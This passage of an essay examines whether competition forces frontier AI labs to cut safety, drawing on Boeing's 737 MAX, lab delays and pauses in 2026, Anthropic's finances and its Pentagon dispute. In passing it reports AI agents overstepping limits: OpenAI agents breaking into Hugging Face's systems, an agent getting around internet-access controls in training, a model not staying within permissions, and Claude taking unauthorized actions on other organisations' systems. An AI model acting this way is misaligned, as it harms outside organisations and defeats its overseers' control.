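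Hausman's result shows that a stronger profit motive doesn't always make a dangerous industry less safe. It is less reassuring about disasters, because meltdowns are so rare that no study could tell whether their chance had doubled, and Hausman had to rely on smaller events. Nuclear plants also aren't racing to invent anything, so an owner who delays a restart by six weeks loses six weeks of sales but doesn't fall behind in technology.

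### Boeing and Airbus

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an inquiry can separate the pressure on a firm from how its managers responded. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet. The following summer, American Airlines, an important Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing decided to update its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, which would have taken much longer.

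Two of the new planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor sent wrong readings to an automatic system called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020. They accepted that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under great financial pressure, but listed this pressure as only one of five main problems. The others were bad technical assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did safety work on the regulator's behalf, and Boeing's influence over the regulator.

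Several of the decisions they described are hard to blame on Airbus:

- Boeing let MCAS act on a single sensor, although the plane had two.
- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the regulator.
- In 2017 Boeing learned that a warning that the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the planes. It kept delivering them and planned to fix the warning in 2020.

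Competition from Airbus gave Boeing a strong reason to offer a more efficient plane quickly. But telling airlines that a warning didn't work would have taken almost no time, so the rush to finish the plane is a poor explanation for Boeing's silence. Boeing may have feared that the truth would reduce sales. That is a form of competitive pressure, but a firm that hides a defect to protect sales can hardly claim it had no alternative.

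Boeing also created some of the pressure itself. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave its managers a reason to play down anything new about the aircraft. The company also had enough money to spend more than $20 billion buying back its own shares from 2013 to 2016, while it was developing the plane.

The investigators had internal emails, test records and interviews with Boeing's staff, but they could not establish what Boeing would have done without Airbus. Managers who wanted to please shareholders might have taken some of the same shortcuts even if Boeing had been a monopoly. Outsiders have much less evidence about most decisions at AI labs.

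### Which conditions hold for frontier labs

Competition seems most likely to lower safety when the harm falls on outsiders, buyers can't see the quality of what they buy, inspection is weak, and the firm is short of money. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives a similar list of reasons why firms take too little care, and argues that several apply to frontier AI. He works for a company that arranges insurance for AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, though he says the company didn't fund the research.

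New York's drivers benefited from passing their emissions tests, but other people breathed the exhaust. Many of the harms from AI also fall on outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

**Quality that buyers can't see.** This condition holds only partly for AI. A business that uses a model soon notices mistakes in ordinary work, but it can't easily tell how likely the model is to help a terrorist or escape its developer's control. If safeguards make a model refuse harmless requests, some customers might even prefer weaker ones, as drivers preferred lenient garages.

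**Weak inspection** is also common in AI, since labs do much of their own safety testing. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit should help, but Anthropic is paying Accenture to do this, much as borrowers pay rating agencies. If labs can choose among several evaluators and replace a strict one, the evaluators may compete to be lenient. A government could reduce this risk by assigning evaluators to labs and setting their fees, though New York's fixed prices show that setting fees isn't enough if clients can still choose who inspects them.

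Labs differ most in **how short of money they are**. A small lab that will have to close unless its next model sells is in roughly the same position as a new garage, while Anthropic has large cash reserves. But a rich lab may still cut corners to win. Boeing had plenty of money and still wasn't careful, and the scientists who rushed their protein structures were mostly competing for credit.

The first three conditions therefore hold at least partly for frontier labs, so it is reasonable to expect competition to reduce their safety. The size of the effect is much harder to predict, because none of these studies involves a few giant firms whose products could cause a worldwide disaster.

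### Why an average doesn't excuse a particular firm

Even in a market where competition lowers standards, some firms keep theirs high. Bennett and colleagues identified the strictest tenth of New York's garages. This group included 10.9% of garages with no rival within 0.2 miles and 9.1% of those with at least one. A lenient garage therefore couldn't truthfully say that no garage with a nearby rival could be strict.

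Those strict garages may have had advantages that others lacked, such as loyal customers or a good location. But to use this as an excuse, a lenient garage would have to show that it lacked those advantages.

Nearby rivals also seem to account for only a small part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite three earlier studies, which estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. An average garage had 1.6 rivals within 0.2 miles. At 0.09 percentage points each, those rivals would explain extra passes equal to about 2% of the cars that would otherwise have failed, or perhaps 6% if the true effect were three times as large. The comparison is rough, because the earlier studies mostly concerned an older kind of test and drivers can travel further than 0.2 miles to find a garage.

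A lab can make the same mistake by treating evidence that competition affects labs in general as proof that it had no choice itself. Suppose that competition cuts safety testing by an average of one week across five labs. One lab might have cut five weeks because it would otherwise have gone bankrupt, and the other four cut nothing. Or all five might have cut a week that they could easily have kept. The average is the same in both cases, but competition forced a lab to cut testing only in the first.

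## What happened when labs held back alone

A lab's own delays are better evidence than an industry average of whether it could have waited, because they show what happened when it slowed down without any promise that its rivals would too. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed in this way. The cost test is whether any of these delays came close to ruining the lab or losing it a position it couldn't win back.

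### The Claude of 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to the company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It was wary of showing the world a more capable model than anyone had yet seen. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic put Claude on sale the following March, ten to twelve months after training it. Anthropic explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk.

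Outsiders can confirm the release dates, but the training date and the motive come from Anthropic. The company may have given up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, but it kept its place at the frontier, even though it was only about a year old when it decided to hold back. The episode supports the labs' claim that if one of them holds back, another will go ahead. Anthropic's restraint could have delayed the chatbot boom only until a rival was ready, six to nine months later.

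A lab may hold back a model for commercial reasons rather than safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reports that Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024, but Amodei later said only that it would arrive "at some point". Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished the model and used it to improve a smaller one that was cheaper to run. If so, Anthropic withheld a working model because selling it made little commercial sense. A lab that says it held back a model for safety therefore needs evidence beyond the fact that it didn't release the model.

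### Mythos

The evidence is better for Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. Anthropic had its first Mythos models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against misuse. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei gave these dates in an October post on X, as Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*.

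Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #162* in April that a leak had revealed Anthropic was keeping Mythos to itself. Two weeks later, *AI #164* explained that Mythos could assemble complex attacks on some of the world's most important software without human help, and that Anthropic had given selected firms access so they could repair the flaws first. Outsiders therefore knew at the time that Anthropic was limiting access and why, though Amodei is still the only source for the February date.

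Amodei estimated that delaying Mythos probably gave up much of a lead of several months. He was defending Anthropic against Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. He listed nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially. Judging from Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, only the Mythos decision involved delaying a model. The others included supporting export controls and refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

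Anthropic still had other models to sell while it held back Mythos. In April it released Claude Opus 4.7, which Mowshowitz presumed was the most advanced model available to the public. The company's revenue more than doubled during the delay, from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German site for investors. Sales might have grown even faster with Mythos on the market, but the company wasn't close to ruin without it.

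A lab also loses less ground to competitors by holding back a release than by stopping work, because it can keep using the model internally and start on its successor. Anthropic probably gave up mostly a lead in commercial products.

The American government complicated the end of the delay in June by objecting to Fable, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had put on general sale, over a supposed way around its safeguards. Mowshowitz recounted in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that Anthropic took Fable down and that Mythos was unavailable too. He thought the objection was baseless.

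This interruption was involuntary, but it helps with the cost test because it shows what happened when Anthropic temporarily lost its best products. Revenue rose another 47% in the third quarter, much slower growth than before. According to thezvi, Anthropic struggled against its rivals in those months because customers disliked several of its models, Fable had data retention problems and OpenAI's Astra was strong.

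### Pauses that followed incidents

OpenAI's first pause of 2026 came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In August the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for models it was preparing to deploy. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its own *Path to Astra*. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run, as AFP (2026) reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*.

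A second pause followed in September, after an agent got around OpenAI's controls on internet access during training. Reuters (2026) then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

Shelving a finished model is a bigger step than pausing training for two weeks, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons for it. Few businesses want an agent that ignores its instructions, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits. OpenAI still had Astra to sell. By late October thezvi was already looking ahead to version 6.2, so OpenAI may have given up one release in a series of frequent releases.

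Anthropic also had incidents in which models, tested without their usual safeguards against hacking, took unauthorised actions on other organisations' systems. The company paused some training over the summer and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work. Axios wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work, "but neither is stopping".

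These pauses show that the labs could stop some work for a few weeks despite competition. They are weaker evidence that the labs would do so without first being publicly embarrassed.

### The delay to pretraining

Amodei says the November delay was different. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model that month but put it off until at least January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's statement that no incident, and no credible concern that one had happened, prompted the decision. The company just wanted to meet a higher standard before training a more powerful model.

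Some people suspected that Anthropic had another reason for the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that rumours spread over the preceding weekend that the company had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown. Nolan also describes pressure from people who care about AI safety. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers had left. If the delay helped Anthropic keep other researchers, that would offset some of what it lost by waiting.

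When Anthropic delayed training, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that it also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model. Anthropic gave no end date for the pause in releases. If it lasts, the pause could cost the company more than the training delay, because it affects models that Anthropic could otherwise sell now.

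But the company kept working on AI capabilities. Smaller research projects continued, and UA.News reports that Amodei admitted they would make up for some, though by no means all, of the lost time.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that when it trains a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model for research on more capable successors. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own over time.

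Anthropic's 14-day wait before its researchers can use a new model probably slows their work very little, because they can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do work that would take about 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose about 2.3 days. Even if the new model doubled their speed, they would lose only seven days. If Anthropic already spent two weeks testing a new model before its researchers could use it, the wait would add no delay.

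### What the labs could afford

Anthropic's finances are unusually well documented because it published a prospectus before selling shares. At the end of June 2026 it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Investors had put in $141.1 billion since it was founded, so the company had used up only about 7% of their money. The November listing raised another $81.3 billion. Added to the June balance, that makes $213 billion, not counting what the company earned and spent after June.

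Anthropic also generated $6.6 billion in cash from operations in the first nine months of the year, on revenue of $33.2 billion and despite an operating loss of $1.3 billion, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*. These are the company's own figures, and no auditor had checked the third quarter. The broker GF Securities estimated that revenue was running at about $81 billion a year by the end of October (*Anthropic-Aktie*, 2026).

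At that rate, Anthropic would lose about $9.3 billion if it sold nothing for six weeks, just over 4% of the $213 billion. During the actual delay, customers could still use the models already on sale. A more realistic danger is that the next model comes out late and some customers leave. If this cost Anthropic 10% of its revenue for a year, it would lose about $8.1 billion, which it could also afford.

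Amodei called the delays in launching models "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. They may well have been, but losing several billion dollars isn't ruinous.

OpenAI's position is harder to judge. It closed a $122 billion funding round in the spring of 2026, as Mowshowitz noted in April, but this doesn't show how much cash it had left in August or what it owed. Still, a two-week pause in training is very unlikely to have threatened a company that had raised that much a few months earlier. The cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra can't be estimated without knowing what the model would have earned.

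### How a rich lab can become a pressed one

Anthropic has promised to spend far more cash than it has. Its cloud contracts of around $450 billion include $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, which it must pay "regardless of actual usage", according to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi. It also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller companies. thezvi estimates that its computing commitments total roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more.

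A company that can cut its spending when sales fall can survive a long delay. One with fixed bills may not. Write $C$ for a lab's cash, $F$ for the payments it can't cancel, $V$ for its other costs and $R$ for its revenue, with the last three measured per year. If the lab spends more than it earns, its money lasts for

$$T = \frac{C}{F + V - R} \text{ years}.$$

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical lab, has $20 billion in cash, annual revenue of $10 billion and annual costs of $9 billion. It makes a small profit, so it can wait for as long as its customers stay. Larch then signs contracts for $15 billion of computing power a year because it expects its next model to raise annual revenue to $25 billion. Its other costs fall to $5 billion a year, since the contracts replace the computing power it used to rent.

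If the model arrives on time, Larch makes $5 billion a year. If revenue stays at $10 billion, it loses $10 billion a year and runs out of money in two years. Its cash, customers and rivals haven't changed, but it can no longer wait indefinitely.

Larch can still afford a short delay. Six weeks without the extra $15 billion in annual revenue would cost it $1.7 billion, less than a tenth of its cash. A long delay would be ruinous because of the contracts, especially if lenders lose confidence and refuse to cover the losses.

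Anthropic is in a similar position on a larger scale. Its revenue in October would have covered the yearly average of its cloud contracts. But the full $800 billion, spread over seven to ten years, would average $80 billion to $114 billion a year. Anthropic would then need at least as much revenue as it had in October just to pay for computing power. The bills are unlikely to be spread evenly, and the company can use much of this capacity to serve customers during a pause in training, but it has clearly bet on rapid growth.

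So Anthropic can truthfully say that a two-year halt in development might ruin it, even though a six-week halt would not. But it signed the computing contracts itself, which weakens this excuse, and Calvin lists these deals among the actions that count against the company. Anthropic could answer that a lab without enough computing power wouldn't be at the frontier, and that rivals would have taken the capacity. Even then, its leaders chose how much of its spending commitments to make non-cancellable, unless suppliers refused to offer more flexible terms.

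### The delays set against the leads

A lab with plenty of cash could still lose its place at the frontier. Amodei says that the gap between leading American labs seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese labs seldom exceeds six to 12 months. The table takes "a few months" to mean three:

| Delay | Length | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a lead of six to 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
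| OpenAI's reinforcement learning pause | 2 weeks | 15% | 4% to 8% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks | 46% | 12% to 23% |
| Anthropic's hold on Mythos | About 4 months | 133% | 33% to 67% |

On these figures, a six-week delay could use up nearly half of Anthropic's lead over another American lab, but would not let a typical Chinese competitor close the gap. The delay to Mythos was long enough for an American rival to catch up, but still left Anthropic some lead over Chinese labs. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, which fits Amodei's range for this one ability.

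The shares in the table assume that rivals keep going at full speed, but OpenAI slowed down too. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, estimated that safety problems had slowed OpenAI about as much as the delay that autumn slowed Anthropic. If this outsider's guess is roughly right, Anthropic lost little ground to its closest rival. Google seems to have carried on. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on Freedom Bunker, which is not a strong source.

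A week of delay also means losing more progress than it used to. The research organisation METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a six-week halt loses about as much progress as a 12-week halt would have in 2025. Anthropic lost less than that because some work continued.

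In 2026, at least, a lab could fall behind without losing "a position it couldn't win back". Anthropic had a poor third quarter against OpenAI, but in October thezvi thought Claude Opus 5.5 had made it clearly the best again. One comeback doesn't rule out that a leader could pull away for good if AI starts to speed up its own development enough, and the labs' case for hurrying depends heavily on that possibility.

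### Why the share price proves little

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay and closed at $106.45. That rise alone does not show that investors reward caution, or that competition for capital puts no pressure on labs to hurry.

But other news moved the price that day. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced funds that track them to buy the shares. Investors were also speculating about Anthropic's work on encryption and about unexpectedly high revenue in November, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* even lists the delay as bad news for the shares and the index and revenue news as good, though it is machine-written and so not a strong source either.

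If the delay alone would have cut the price by 5%, the other news would have had to raise it by 22% to produce the actual rise. That is a large increase, but the share was unusually volatile and had been trading for less than two weeks. Five days earlier it had fallen to $73.85, well below the $83 at which Anthropic sold it. *Anthropic-Aktie* concludes that outsiders cannot tell which cause mattered most.

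Even if the delay did raise the share price, investors may have liked it because they expected it to be short, or because it might help Anthropic with regulators. They might react very differently to a year's delay. The day's trading shows only that Anthropic's leaders could delay for at least six weeks without driving away their new shareholders.

### What they had said about acting alone

In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not commit to unilaterally following its recommendations for the whole industry. That same month, it was withholding a model, Mythos, from general release. The two are consistent, since delaying one model is easier than promising to delay every model that might need it.

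In June, Anthropic called for a joint slowdown and said that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, didn't believe the company was sincere. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted him as saying that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The November delay is evidence against that prediction, though weaker evidence than an open-ended halt would have been.

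The October prospectus is harder to reconcile with what followed. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would admit outside evaluators but that any further pacing had to be industry-wide. Five weeks later it announced that it had delayed its next model on its own. Amodei presents the six-week delay as a very substantial step towards pacing the frontier, which makes it hard for Anthropic to argue that the delay is too small to count as pacing. He says only that the company decided on the delay "recently", so it is unclear whether it had already decided when it sold its shares.

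Calvin also quotes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". If this were literally true, any delay that risked the lead would be self-defeating. Amodei contradicts it in his own essay, where he writes that a company can raise standards to some extent without leading.

In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks AI can be built safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic could not make that promise if competition left it unable to stop. His position makes sense if "infeasible" means that one company can't stop AI development worldwide, and that Anthropic could stop its own work but thinks it shouldn't.

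OpenAI has made fewer statements that its pauses could contradict. In June it wrote that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That statement is about who should have authority over the industry, so it is consistent with OpenAI pausing its own training two months later.

The labs also predict that restraint by one lab won't slow the others, and the record supports this prediction better. OpenAI answered Amodei's November essay within hours, but it proposed limits that would rise in stages as safety methods improved. It did not announce a matching delay, though one may come later. OpenAI did limit the release of a hacking model soon after Anthropic restricted Mythos, but it might have done so anyway.

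The labs' actions so far cast much more doubt on the claim that a lab would lose too much by slowing down alone than on the claim that doing so achieves little.

### Room to wait, or only room for short delays

Someone who thinks the labs have more freedom than they admit can point out that Anthropic held its best model back from general sale for four months and remained one of the two leading labs. It then delayed training with more than $200 billion behind it. OpenAI also dropped a planned release and kept operating. If the labs could survive these decisions, a lab in the same position that skipped a few weeks of testing could not honestly say that competition had left it no choice.

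A sceptic could still doubt that the delays were much of a sacrifice. Most were short, and OpenAI's followed incidents that would have raised legal concerns at any company. Scripps News notes that Anthropic was still releasing updates to Mythos and Fable in the autumn. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that some of Anthropic's decisions involved real sacrifices, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them, in ways the public can't easily see. He adds that at other times the company doesn't do the right thing.

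The hardest question to settle is whether the November delay was real. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. That is a reasonable guess, but it depends on an employee knowing the original schedule and being willing to speak.

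Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, made the same complaint about the summer pauses. He told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought the labs still lacked serious controls to prevent further incidents, so the pauses may not have improved safety much. METR's access to Anthropic suggests that verification is possible. An evaluator who could see the training schedule and how the company used its computers could check whether it had delayed the large run.

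These cases are also a biased sample, because labs choose when to hold back and are most likely to do it when waiting would hurt them least. If Anthropic delays only when it has a lead, cash and another model to sell, its delays will always look manageable. They are weak evidence of how much waiting would have hurt it when it chose not to wait.

The sceptic's doubts mostly concern how much credit the labs deserve. They do much less to support the claim that holding back alone would ruin a lab, because a delay that cost less than the company says is even stronger evidence that it could afford to wait. Anthropic's delays in 2026, which lasted weeks and in one case four months, cost it money but didn't threaten its survival. Whether it could survive a year's delay is still unknown, and its contracts give some reason to doubt that it could. Amodei has said that he will extend the training delay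 if Anthropic hasn't made enough progress by January. If Google and OpenAI kept releasing better models during an extension, it would test the company's ability to wait more severely than anything it has done so far.

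## Whether labs under the same pressure behave alike

OpenAI and Anthropic could both bear the delays they chose in 2026, but two examples aren't enough to establish what every lab would do. If competition determines how careful a lab is, labs facing the same competition should be about equally careful, whoever runs them.

### How far the safety ratings spread

The best-known comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping very powerful AI under control), governance and information sharing. Seven experts graded each company in each area, using what the companies had published and their answers to a survey. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The evidence ends on June 3, so the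 ratings don't cover the pauses of the summer and autumn.

Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI scored 0.65 and China's DeepSeek 0.47, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported, and the French company Mistral came last. The best and worst American labs, Anthropic and xAI, are about two points apart, or half the scale. But Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs whose positions are most alike, are only 0.38 apart.

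The scores are a rough guide. eWeek points out that they don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a difference of 0.38 is more than ordinary disagreement between judges. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, the advocacy group whose Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic's record.

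Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and they received the four lowest scores. Their scores may partly reflect the missing answers. Mistral said that the index doesn't suit how it develops open models. Still, a questionnaire takes a few days to answer, so competition is a poor reason for not responding.

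The leading labs have all backed away from the promises that would slow them down most. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped a pledge to pause unilaterally as a model neared a danger threshold. No company earned more than a C- for existential safety. Environmental determinism predicts this shared retreat, although the labs may also have copied one another. Anthropic's higher overall grade comes more from its openness, research and governance, which take less time away from building models than a pause would.

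The ratings also change faster than the companies' circumstances seem to. In the December 2025 edition, xAI came fourth and Meta sixth, both with grades in the D range (Fortune, 2025). Seven months later Meta was fourth, and xAI had dropped to seventh with an F. xAI's owner, Elon Musk's SpaceX, was rich, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the drop.

### The Pentagon's demand

The closest thing to a controlled comparison took place over a few days in February 2026, when one customer dealt with two labs about the same kind of work.

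The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, already used Claude on its classified networks for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. In mid-2025 it had awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It now wanted AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. On February 26, Amodei (2026) announced in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic would not give up two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

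He objected to domestic surveillance on principle. He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a complete picture of anyone's life. He thought the law hadn't caught up with this. His objection to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person, was narrower. He thought they might one day be vital to national defence, but that current models weren't reliable enough. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability and the department hadn't accepted.

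The department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which according to Amodei the government had never done to an American company. It had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards. Amodei said the threats to apply the label and to use the Act contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that Claude was essential.

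On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the label. Within hours Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had its own agreement for classified work.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It says it can enforce them because its models will run only in the cloud and not on weapons, it controls the filters, and its own security-cleared staff will be involved. OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also says that it opposed the label on Anthropic and asked the department to offer every lab the same terms.

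The contract wording that OpenAI published is looser than the company's red lines. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI replies that an autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon, which the agreement doesn't allow, and that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed.

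Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) objected that the company asked the public to trust its protections without proof. On March 2 OpenAI and the department added wording that bars intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement. The added wording covers the example Amodei had given four days earlier. OpenAI says it only made existing principles explicit. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may still allow surveillance as a by-product of something else.

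If OpenAI's technical controls work as it says, the two labs kept nearly the same limits but disagreed about how to secure them. If the contract's critics are right, OpenAI accepted surveillance terms that Anthropic had refused.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic received formal notice of the label on March 4. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that the label applied only to work done directly under the department's contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. He promised to keep supplying the military at nominal cost while it switched to other companies. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post that he had written within hours of the announcements. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

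The government had used two laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company sued in two courts. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's note. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

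On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

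The appeals court's reasoning could apply to other labs. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push out updates. OpenAI also trains its own models and has kept control of the filters around them. A lab that keeps the technical ability to enforce a limit therefore has some reason to fear the same label, at least if it gets into a dispute with the department.

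Anthropic's direct loss was small. The contract was worth at most $200 million, less than 2% of the company's $11.6 billion in sales between April and June. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that sales in the same quarter of 2025 were $787 million, and that nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from fewer than 1,000. The indirect loss is harder to measure. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Sales might have grown faster without the dispute, but the refusal didn't ruin the company.

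The department initially demanded that all military contractors stop working with Anthropic, according to Transformer. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, are military contractors, so the company could have lost the computers it runs on if the government had fully enforced the demand. The law turned out to be narrower, but Amodei couldn't have known that in February, and Anthropic refused while it still faced that threat.

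### How well the two labs match

Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same department in the same week, but from different positions. Anthropic already had classified work to lose, while OpenAI had none, and the government had just pushed out OpenAI's closest rival. If anything, the pressure on Anthropic was stronger, yet Anthropic refused, which competition alone can't easily explain.

A determinist could answer that Anthropic's circumstances gave it more reason to refuse. Some of its customers and researchers chose it for its reputation for caution, and it might have lost both by giving in. Refusing did bring it new users. This is a fair point, but the founders had chosen to build that reputation, and John Child counted attracting such customers among the freedoms of a firm's leaders.

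The Pentagon's pressure was also unusual because the threat came from a customer with the powers of a government. Rivals mattered less directly, by making it easier for the Pentagon to replace a lab that refused its terms. A department has much less reason to compromise with a lab it can replace within hours, so OpenAI's readiness to sign weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, whether or not OpenAI intended that.

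Anthropic's refusal covered only two uses, and it went on supplying the military for everything else. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still criticised the company for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians.

Anthropic had also loosened its policy on pausing the same week. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives" and called Anthropic the most striking case. He was right about the safety policy, but Anthropic had just resisted a much more immediate threat over weapons and surveillance. Because the same leaders gave way on one practice and held firm on another, it makes little sense to call a whole lab either constrained or free.

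### Google and Meta while their rivals paused

In the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training. Google seems to have kept releasing models, though it may have been cautious with some of them. In late October thezvi described Argon, a Gemini 4 model, as still in its evaluation period.

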